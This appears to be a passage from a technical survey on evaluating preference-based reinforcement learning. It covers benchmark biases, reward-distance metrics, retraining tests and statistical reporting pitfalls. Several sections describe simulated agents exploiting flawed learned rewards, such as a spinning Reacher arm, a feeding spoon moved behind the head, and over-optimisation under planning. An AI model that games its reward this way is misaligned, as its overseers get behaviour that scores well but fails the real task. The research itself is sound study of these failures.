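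Walker2d-medium-expert is the exception. Yuan and colleagues report that PrefMoE beat an agent trained on the true reward there, and suggest that learned rewards may capture something that hand-designed ones miss. But in the other study, an agent trained with zero reward scored 106.2, only about two points less than PrefMoE, and one trained on the true reward scored 111.0. PrefMoE's score therefore provides very little evidence about the quality of its learned reward.

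Comparisons across papers are only a rough guide, because small differences in set-up can have large effects on scores. When Li, Misra and colleagues removed the falls from Hopper-medium-replay, IQL's score with the true reward dropped from 61.0 to 6.1. Their zero-reward score of 16.5 comes from data without the falls, so a zero reward might do better in Yuan and colleagues' set-up. Yuan and colleagues would have to run this control themselves to find out, which requires no labels and only a code change to overwrite the rewards.

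Other recent papers also compare preference-based methods. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, report that policies trained on their learned rewards were competitive with those trained on other methods' rewards. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) compares its method with an agent trained on the true reward and with three other preference-based methods. These comparisons show how a method performs relative to others, but much of every method's score could come from the data. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its locomotion tasks from Hopper and Walker2d, the two robots with a length bias, so control runs would be especially useful there.

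### Datasets that separate good rewards from bad ones

Offline benchmarks can still be useful when the recordings are diverse, because the reward then matters much more. In Li, Misra and colleagues' experiments, the true reward beat the wrong ones by a wide margin on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. A researcher who wants to keep using D4RL could choose these datasets and HalfCheetah-medium-expert, and give less weight to Hopper-medium.

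*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses ExORL instead, a collection of recordings from agents that explored without a task reward. Its 16 tasks include several for the Control Suite's Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. Because the agents were not rewarded for walking or running, staying close to their behaviour is unlikely to be enough to do well on these tasks.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) notes that most offline preference papers rely on D4RL, and introduces new datasets to avoid the problem. These use tasks from the Control Suite and from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. On Meta-World's box-closing task, an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 93% of the time, while one trained on a plain reward network with 500 labels succeeded 10% of the time, so the recordings alone are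 clearly not enough to learn this task. Several methods previously tested mainly on D4RL rarely did better than the plain network on the new data, so their earlier advantages may not have come from better rewards.

Choi and colleagues' own method, LiRE, places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there. It raised the success rate on the box task to 52% with the same number of labels. On the Control Suite's Hopper, its return was 99, compared with 54 for a version of the plain network and 158 for the true reward. Performance on these tasks therefore has room to rise or fall with the quality of the reward.

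Switching simulators does not by itself ensure that performance depends on the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues found that ATAC trained with wrong rewards on Meta-World often matched or outperformed imitation. They had marked each success as the end of an episode, which biased the data towards reaching the goal. Even with diverse data, the algorithm has to be able to use the reward. On HalfCheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones, while CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 with any wrong one.

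Another solution is to train several different behaviours from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and removed the early endings so that the pole could swing all the way round. They used preferences to train one agent to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one anticlockwise. In episodes of 200 steps, the agents performed the intended behaviour for an average of 111, 128 and 190 steps, compared with 23, 71 and 72 in the recordings. The data and the algorithm were the same each time, so the difference between the clockwise and anticlockwise agents must have come from the labels.

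## Tests of the learned reward itself

An agent can earn a high true return even if its learned reward is wrong about most of what a robot could do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, it heads for C, the outcome the user likes least. Conversely, a good learned reward can produce a bad agent if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it.

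McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that someone who needs one working policy in one environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. But anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for example to train a larger network or try a stronger algorithm, needs to test the reward separately from the agent.

### Predicting labels on held-out clips

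The test that takes the least compute is to keep some labelled pairs, often 10%, out of training and count how often the network gives the preferred clip the higher total predicted reward. It requires no extra simulation and works with both human and scripted labels.

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the network ranks clips in the right order. Suppose three clips have true values of 0, 10 and 11, and the network scores them 0, 1 and 11. Its accuracy is 100% because it ranks every pair correctly. Now suppose an agent can choose between a safe gait that always produces the second clip and a risky gait that produces the first or third with equal probability. The safe gait is better, with a true value of 10 against an average of 5.5, but the learned reward gives the safe gait 1 and the risky gait an average of 5.5.

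Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose also reporting the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between items. For example, if the true gaps are 10, 11 and 1 and the predicted gaps are 1, 11 and 10, the correlation is about −0.34. Computing it exactly requires the true values, which are available in scripted benchmarks but generally not in human data.

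A more serious weakness is that the held-out clips usually come from the same recordings as the training clips. Once an agent starts to maximise the learned reward, its behaviour changes, and the test provides little evidence of whether the reward is accurate for the new behaviour.

### Rewards based on irrelevant features

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how badly learned rewards can fail in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks, Reacher and two in which a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch. None involves walking, but the method is the usual one for synthetic preferences. They recorded an expert agent with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and a script used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of episodes. They then trained new agents on the learned reward for a million steps,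 with three seeds per task.

| Task | Accuracy on test labels | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On Reacher, agents trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward and had a true return of −42.7, while agents trained on the true reward scored 3.4 on the learned reward and had a true return of −5.6. The learned reward was much higher for the worse behaviour, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the poor true return.

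The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun instead of reaching for the target. In the recordings, faster joints went with slightly higher true reward, and the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its ranking of recorded episodes, where speeds were moderate, but an agent can spin so much faster than in the recordings that the speed term outweighs everything else in the learned reward. In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the agent could raise its score by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

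Tien and colleagues use the term causal confusion for cases where the learned reward depends on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. On Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed from the network's input. Removing such features didn't help on the feeding task, where the network used a relevant feature in the wrong way.

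Noisy labels made the agents worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. With B-Pref's Stochastic and Skip teachers, accuracy was at least as high as with the Oracle, but the agents performed far worse. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than networks with 98.5%. Penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour reduced its performance further.

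All the labels in these main experiments came from fixed recordings, a setup already known to cause problems, so the failure rates may not apply when a teacher keeps labelling new behaviour. A network can rely on the wrong features even when it learns from exact reward values. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), one such network closely matched the true reward in the grid world where it was trained, but in a modified version with the same goal, it gave a reward of about zero when the agent reached the goal.

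One possible remedy is to ask the teacher for a reason as well as a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so a network could predict every label from colour alone. They then swapped the colours.

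Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a clip as a vector φ and uses a frozen language model to turn the task description and the stated reason into vectors θ and ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits the clip's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

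Training makes the reward from the first part explain the label. In the version that did best on the cubes, training also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equal reward, so that colour cannot explain the choice.

On the task of picking up the larger cube, a plain Bradley-Terry network predicted 98% of labels correctly before the swap and 54% after it. Training on a second task in which the larger cube had the other colour raised accuracy after the swap to 60%. Adding the reasons as an extra prediction target gave 62%, and ReCouPLe gave 82%. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when three quarters of the labels came without a reason. With four training tasks, its advantage over the network without reasons was smaller on picking, at 77% compared with 71%, and it did worse on pulling, at 86% compared with 91%.

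A script wrote the reasons, and in the cube experiments the main one was that the cube was larger, which identifies exactly the right feature. A person comparing two clips of Hopper might give a vague reason, or one that didn't determine their choice. Hwang and colleagues list unreliable and costly reasons among the method's limitations.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because very different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy. Nor does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. If Φ is torso height, Hopper gets a bonus for rising and loses it when it sinks.

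Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore such differences. It has three steps:

1. Remove any shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\overline{m}$$

2. Evaluate both standard forms on a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute their Pearson correlation ρ.
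3. Convert the correlation to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the first step, m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and moving to a random state, and $\overline{m}$ is the average of m over random states. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. The correlation then removes differences in scale. Two equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exactly opposed ones 1. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent method that scales both standard forms to the same size and takes half the distance between them. It also describes DARD, a variant that keeps the correlation but computes the standard form differently.

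Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward:

$$\text{return lost} \leq \frac{16K\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, grows if the sample under-represents what the two best policies do. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.069, it is at least 110 times ‖R‖₂, while an agent that earned ‖R‖₂ at every step would collect a discounted total of only 100 times ‖R‖₂.

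Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards for HalfCheetah and Hopper, but they tested learned rewards in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They computed EPIC on transitions from random behaviour, from an expert and from a mixture of the two, then trained new agents on each reward with nine seeds.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of new agents |
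|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (AIRL, states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The reward learned from comparisons was close to the true one and trained good agents, even after the researchers moved the wall. They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so Mirage's EPIC score was nearly perfect on samples of either behaviour, and the flaw showed up only on a mixture of the two.

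Tien and colleagues found the same dependence on the sample. Rewards learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels when compared on the training recordings, but further from it when compared on the behaviour of agents trained on those rewards.

EPIC is also unaffected by constants added to the reward, which matter when episodes can end early. On Gym's Hopper, it would give a distance of zero between a reward that trains the robot to hop and a shifted copy that trains it to fall over. Researchers whose episodes can end early therefore need to check the constant separately.

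### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

In the same PointMaze experiment, the agent that trained alongside the AIRL reward got a true return of −5.4, almost as good as training on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished reward got −27.3. Retraining directly tests whether a reward can teach the task from scratch, and Ibarz and colleagues had already seen Atari rewards fail this test.

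McKinney and colleagues looked for a cause using HalfCheetah, where a new agent can't get a good score just by surviving. Each reward network learned from 2,000 scripted comparisons of 50-step clips, collected evenly over 50 rounds. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, so that its training totaled between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward networks, froze them, and trained five new agents on each one. The new agents used soft actor-critic with the same settings as the original agent.

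With more training, true returns rose for the original agents but fell for the new ones. Someone judging only by the original agents would therefore have picked the rewards that produced the worst new agents.

The clips sent for labelling may explain this result. With 8 million steps, the original agent became good early on, and most of the clips showed fast running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered slow, middling and fast behaviour more evenly. A new agent starts out flailing, so it needs a reward that scores slightly less bad movement above bad movement. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it, for example by adding clips of poor running to the 8-million-step data.

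They also tried averaging several reward networks, but only in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents seldom visited the other room, and single networks sometimes gave states there a high reward by accident. Some new agents went to those states and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks tended to shrink these accidental rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as the original one. Averaging made little difference to the original agents' returns, so the usual evaluation would have missed the benefit.

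EPIC and retraining can give conflicting results. In another small grid world, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of training, but new agents trained on the learned reward still learned the task.

The result also depends on how long the new agent trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new agents trained for much longer than those used during the repair.

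### Where learned and true return part

That deterioration is an example of over-optimisation, in which continued training raises the learned return but lowers the true return. To look for it, researchers can save the policy at intervals, run each saved version and plot its total under both rewards. Typically both curves rise at first, and over-optimisation begins where the true return turns down. (Language-model researchers draw similar curves.)

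The same frozen reward network has to score all the saved policies. While the network is still learning, the scale of its output changes, so learned returns computed at different points in training are not comparable. Normalising the output to a mean of zero makes the problem worse, because the average learned reward then stays near zero however much the agent improves.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured over-optimisation on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They did not train a policy on the learned reward. Their agent used a planner that starts from a policy copied from recorded behaviour, simulates 256 noisy variations of its next 20 actions, and weights each plan by exp(ηĴ), where Ĵ is the plan's learned return. It then executes the first action of the weighted average. Raising η makes the search harder, as longer training would. For a plan drawn according to these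 weights, they prove that

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[J] = \operatorname{Cov}(J, \hat{J})$$

where J is the true return. Harder search helps as long as the true and learned returns are positively correlated among the plans the planner currently favours, and starts to hurt when that correlation turns negative. The correlation across all recorded behaviour doesn't enter into it.

The reward networks learned from 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons per robot. These are the average true returns over 200-step episodes:

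| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planning | 412 | 502 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 |
| True reward, gentle search | 884 | 575 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 |

On HalfCheetah, harder search helped with the true reward but hurt with the learned one, which is clear evidence of over-optimisation. The Hopper result is less clear because harder search hurt even with the true reward. A planner that looks only 20 steps ahead can miss a later fall.

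Tests on recorded data were a poor guide to these failures. For a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, one network predicted 88% of held-out labels, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return among the plans the planner was choosing between. For Hopper, the correlation was just 0.08 per step on the recorded data but 0.66 among the plans. The most accurate network, at 97%, learned from 300 drawer pairs labelled by one of the researchers, yet with hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The researcher had called 55 of those pairs too close to judge, so the labels lacked the distinctions the planner needed to choose among plans that differ only slightly.

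When half of the 500 labels came from the planner's own behaviour, the return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This fits the earlier evidence in favour of labelling throughout training. However, most of these figures are averages of only 10 to 20 runs, and a trained policy may exploit a reward differently from a planner.

With scripted labels on the drawer task, the learned return rose as the true return fell, as expected. With human labels, and on a task where the arm slides a plate, both returns fell. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner was choosing plans that looked good for 20 steps but failed when it planned again.

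*CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards computed from images, reports a case in which robots succeeded more often but one kind of failure also became more common. A plot of task success alone would not show that increase.

One response is to stop training before the proxy and true returns diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule in small environments. The rule always prevented the drop in true return, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

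B-Pref includes plots of learned and true reward over time. If the two lines rise and fall together on behaviour from the agent that trained on the learned reward, that is weak evidence that the network has recovered the true reward. The teacher labelled that behaviour most, so agreement there is to be expected. The AIRL rewards in PointMaze were probably reasonable along the original agent's path too, but they still failed to train new agents. Walking makes the lines even easier to match, because the robot repeats the same stride and any quantity that varies with the stride will seem to track the true reward.

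Such plots would be stronger evidence if they also showed behaviour the agent did not produce, such as random movement, falls and the attempts of agents trained on the frozen reward.

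## Statistical and reporting errors in published returns

A sound method tested on a suitable task can still get a misleading score. Training results vary by chance, researchers choose which results to publish, and the same return can look good or bad depending on the number it is divided by. These problems affect all of reinforcement learning, but in preference-based research, researchers can also leave labels out of their counts and look at a true reward that their agents never receive.

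### Too few runs

Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end very differently. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some produce bigger gaps than others, so the p-value should not be taken literally. But a paper comparing two methods over five runs each could easily have reported such a gap as progress. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used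 five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

A short calculation shows how little five runs can establish. Suppose a method's returns have a standard deviation of 150, which is typical of the agents that Li, Kethireddy and Das trained on noisy labels. The standard error of the average over five runs is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{150}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 67$$

The difference between two such methods' averages has a standard error of about 95, because both averages are uncertain. If one method is truly better by 100 points, a standard significance test will detect this only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 36 runs of each method. *How Many Random Seeds?* uses this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to estimate how many seeds an experiment needs.

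The number of runs needed for a precise estimate of return depends heavily on the robot and the algorithm. Using five runs for each, Henderson and colleagues got a 95% interval of 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO on Hopper and 1,920 to 4,165 for PPO on HalfCheetah.

An average return may also not match the return of any single run. In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the system keeps the changes that raise the return. One of the resulting programs averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten on the hill-climbing task MountainCar. Each run either succeeded, with a return of about −130, or failed, with exactly −200. By chance, two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten. Reporting that eight of the ten runs succeeded is more informative than either average.

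Error bars are easy to misread because papers draw different quantities. Henderson and colleagues plot the standard error, while the learning curves in B-Pref show the standard deviation. In the example with a standard deviation of 150, the standard error is 67, and a 95% interval for the average extends about 186 points in each direction.

Preference-based studies also need to state which steps each run repeats. If a researcher fits one reward network and trains ten agents on it, all ten share that network's mistakes. The spread in their returns shows how much policy training varies, but not how much results would vary with new clips and labels. McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward networks for each setting and five agents on each network, which separates the two kinds of variation. For a claim about reward learning, that design provides ten independent results per setting, and treating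 the 50 agents as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Extra test episodes don't count as additional runs, because they only measure the same finished policy more precisely.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Most researchers have enough compute for between three and ten runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from so few runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to imitate published studies. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons would have required 50 to 100 runs.

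They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the normalised scores from every run and task, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0 have an ordinary mean of 0.925, which one exceptional run raises considerably. The interquartile mean averages only 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives 0.725. If the best run had scored 30, the ordinary mean would be 4.3 and the interquartile mean would not change.

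Trimming the scores can also hide failures. If a method's reward network goes wrong in a fifth of its runs and the robot learns nothing, the interquartile mean may discard all of those runs. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) uses the ordinary mean partly to include the worst results. Failed runs matter to anyone who needs a reliable method, so a paper that reports the interquartile mean should also report how many runs failed.

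To show uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals. A program resamples the existing runs with replacement thousands of times, recalculates the average each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. With several tasks, it resamples each task's runs separately. On the 26 games, these intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and none can contain a score worse than the worst of the three.

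Lee and colleagues used both tools in B-Pref, with ten runs, but reported each task separately, so each interval depends on only ten scores. Agarwal and colleagues had 260 scores with the same number of runs per game, and they warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but suggests checking whether the distribution of scores allows Student's t intervals, which need less data.

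Small samples have probably produced many false claims of progress on the simulated robots. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results for nine algorithms on six Control Suite tasks and found that most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were supposed to improve on. The algorithms' confidence intervals overlapped widely, but overlap doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. A confidence interval for the difference between them is a better check.

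### Ranking methods can take hundreds of runs

Jordan and colleagues doubt that better statistics can make up for small samples. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, to measure true average performance almost exactly. They then simulated studies of 10 to 1,000 runs and checked how often the bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true average.

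With equal weight on each environment, some of the intervals failed too often with fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Even at 100 runs, they were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was clearly ahead. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty, while adding algorithms of similar quality made the best one harder to identify.

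Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs can be enough, but they set a different standard from Jordan and colleagues, who required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time and averaged over fewer tasks. Jordan and colleagues also called for hundreds of runs to rank algorithms that perform similarly. A researcher who wants to show that a reward network does better than a constant reward may need far fewer, because the difference can be much larger.

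Li, Ge and colleagues report that three training runs of a million steps took 4 to 10 hours on a GPU. At that rate, 100 runs would take roughly 130 to 330 hours. Doing 100 runs for each combination of B-Pref's two walking tasks, two methods and six teachers would take roughly 3,000 to 8,000 hours.

Jordan and colleagues recommend weaker claims about rankings and more experiments that test how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included an experiment testing how an algorithm works. In preference-based research, one such experiment is to train new agents on a frozen reward. This still requires repeated runs, but unlike a ranking, it can explain why a method failed.

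### Picking the best result

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky results. Suppose a researcher saves ten versions of a policy during training, all with a true average return of 700, and measures each with an error whose standard deviation is 50. The highest measurement will be about 777 on average.

Discarding poor runs inflates the average return. Henderson and colleagues note that papers sometimes report only the best few of their runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 150, keeping the best five of ten runs raises the average by about 110 points. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can make this mistake without noticing when they choose among seeds.

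Different rules for selecting scores can reverse a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues describe two Atari algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL appeared to beat DER, but CURL's published scores used a maximum over evaluations and DER's did not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, its results were far above CURL's published results.

Publishing the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) with the highest true return also hides over-optimisation of a learned reward, because it leaves out the later fall in true return. A user without access to the true reward would see only the learned return, which may still be rising, and would have no reason to stop at the peak. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes the effect of lucky measurements, but the researcher has still used the true reward to decide when to stop. Reporting the final policy after a number of steps fixed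 in advance avoids both problems.

Selection is a bigger concern in automated searches because they generate many candidates. *RLDiscover* tries about 240 programs in each search. If all of them were equally good, the best measured score would be about 2.8 standard deviations too high. The system limits this effect by testing in stages. It trains each program briefly with one seed, then the more promising ones for longer with two seeds, then five finalists for a million steps with three seeds each.

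Li, Ge and colleagues also re-ran the winners for their PPO and DQN experiments and reported the new scores. These were lower than the scores used for selection on seven of nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on their normalised scale, and higher on the other two. Selection bias would produce this pattern, although seven or more declines out of nine would happen about 9% of the time by chance. Their standard protocol also uses the same three seed numbers each time, so a re-run with new seeds would have been a stricter test. Re-running winners is still a good practice for preference-based studies to copy, since it takes only one extra set of runs per winner.

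### Tuning on the true return

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues optimised every method's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) separately for each environment. PEBBLE's learning rate was 0.0005 on Walker and 0.0001 on Quadruped, and the teacher labelled new pairs every 20,000 steps on Walker and every 30,000 on Quadruped. They don't name the measure they optimised, but it was presumably the true return, which is also what they report.

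Someone who needed preferences because they had no reward function could not choose among 20 settings by their true return. If they could calculate that return, they could train the agent on the true reward without a teacher. The choice conveys only about four bits of information, less than five error-free labels, but it is based directly on the final result and may determine whether training works at all. A method tuned this way with 500 labels has therefore used more information about the true reward than those labels provide.

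Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Atari. The SimPLe algorithm beat Rainbow, the leading method, when both had only 100,000 actions to learn from. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for that amount of experience, without changing the algorithm, and it beat SimPLe. PEBBLE, often the baseline for new preference-based methods, could be underrated in the same way if researchers tune their own method for each robot but copy PEBBLE's settings from an older paper.

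One fair alternative is to tune on some tasks and test on others. A researcher could choose settings on Walker and Cheetah, freeze them, and report results on Quadruped. This resembles the situation of a user who has benchmarks but no reward for the new task. Jordan and colleagues go further and compare only algorithms that leave no settings for the user to choose.

Researchers can also tune with labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs is easy to measure, but the Reacher experiments by Tien and colleagues show that it can predict the agent's performance poorly. A more direct method is to train one agent per setting and ask the teacher which behaves better. A knockout contest between 20 agents takes 19 comparisons, although clips of similar quality may need several each. Learned returns can't replace these comparisons, because each agent's reward network has its own scale and an agent that exploits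 its network's errors may score highest. With either method, the labels used for tuning should count toward the label budget.

### Dividing by a reference return

B-Pref divides an agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. This is reasonable for the Control Suite's walking tasks, where returns cannot be negative. But when both returns are negative, a worse agent gets a higher ratio. If the reference agent gets −4 and the agent under test gets −8, the ratio is 2, which wrongly suggests that the tested agent did twice as well. On Reacher, Tien and colleagues' agent trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun, for a true return of −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the agent trained on the true reward. The plain ratio would give the spinning agent a score of 7.6.

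Jordan and colleagues subtract a minimum, a, from both returns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - a}{\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{ref}}] - a}$$

Here x is the return of the agent under test, and the expectation is the reference agent's average return. With a minimum of −20, a return of −8 against a reference of −4 gives 12/16, or 0.75, so the worse agent gets the lower score. HalfCheetah has no obvious lowest return, so researchers usually subtract the return of a random policy, as D4RL does. In the experiments by Shin and colleagues, the random policy's return was −285.8.

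Normalised scores also need a realistic minimum. Li, Ge and colleagues' original program got −200, the worst possible return, on every MountainCar seed, yet its normalised score was 0.908. The improved program, which usually reached the hilltop, scored 0.937. Judging from these scores, the scale's zero point is around −1,900, far below any return the task can produce. Li, Ge and colleagues point out the fault and tell readers to look at the success rate instead.

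Ratios also become very large when the baseline is close to zero. The biggest gain in *RLDiscover* is a 363-fold increase on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The average return rose from 5.0 to 1,825.1, and the standard deviation of the new returns was 1,875.4. On a similar pick-and-place task, the three runs returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Their average is 141 times the baseline, but two of the three runs learned almost nothing.

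Even a large reference return depends on who wrote the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A preference-based agent with a return of 800 would score 0.41, 0.96 or 3.9, depending on which one the researcher divided by. *RLDiscover* shows how much a reported improvement can depend on the starting point. These are its results for soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah, starting from the researchers' own code and from CleanRL, a public library, with the same network size and hyperparameters:

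| Starting code | Return before | Return after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 5,093.6 | 9,053.7 | 77.7% |
| CleanRL | 11,002.4 | 11,064.9 | 0.6% |

After a gain of 77.7%, the first program was still worse than CleanRL's unmodified code.

The reference return also comes from a limited number of runs. Suppose a preference-based agent averages 600 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 150, and the reference agent averages 800 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 200. The ratio is 0.75. Treating 800 as exact gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 ± 0.12, but including the uncertainty in both averages widens it to about ± 0.16. Bootstrapping both sets of runs accounts for both sources of uncertainty. This matters most for a claim that preferences work as well as the true reward, and less for a comparison between two preference-based methods divided by the same reference,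 because an error in the reference shifts both scores in the same direction.

### Counting labels and simulator steps

Researchers compare preference-based methods by how few labels they need, so the reported count should include every label the method used. If a paper reports 500 labels and a tenth of them were held out to check the reward network, the network was trained on 450. If the 50 held-out labels were collected in addition to the 500, the method used 550.

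When B-Pref's Skip teacher discards a pair, it produces no label, but a person would have had to watch both clips before skipping it. If a teacher skips 30% of pairs and the paper counts only the answers, 1,000 labels require viewing about 1,430 pairs. B-Pref's pseudocode asks the teacher a fixed number of questions per session, which suggests that skipped pairs count toward the budget, but the paper does not say so. This affects the comparison between teachers, because the Skip teacher beat the Oracle on Quadruped and, if skips counted, did so with fewer usable labels.

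Tuning can use many more labels than the final experiment. For the robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues chose PrefPPO's settings from four options for the interval between sessions and five for the number of questions per session. Trying each of the 20 combinations once with 10,000 labels would take 200,000 labels. Scripted labels are free, so researchers have little reason to count them, but a user with human labellers would have to pay for them.

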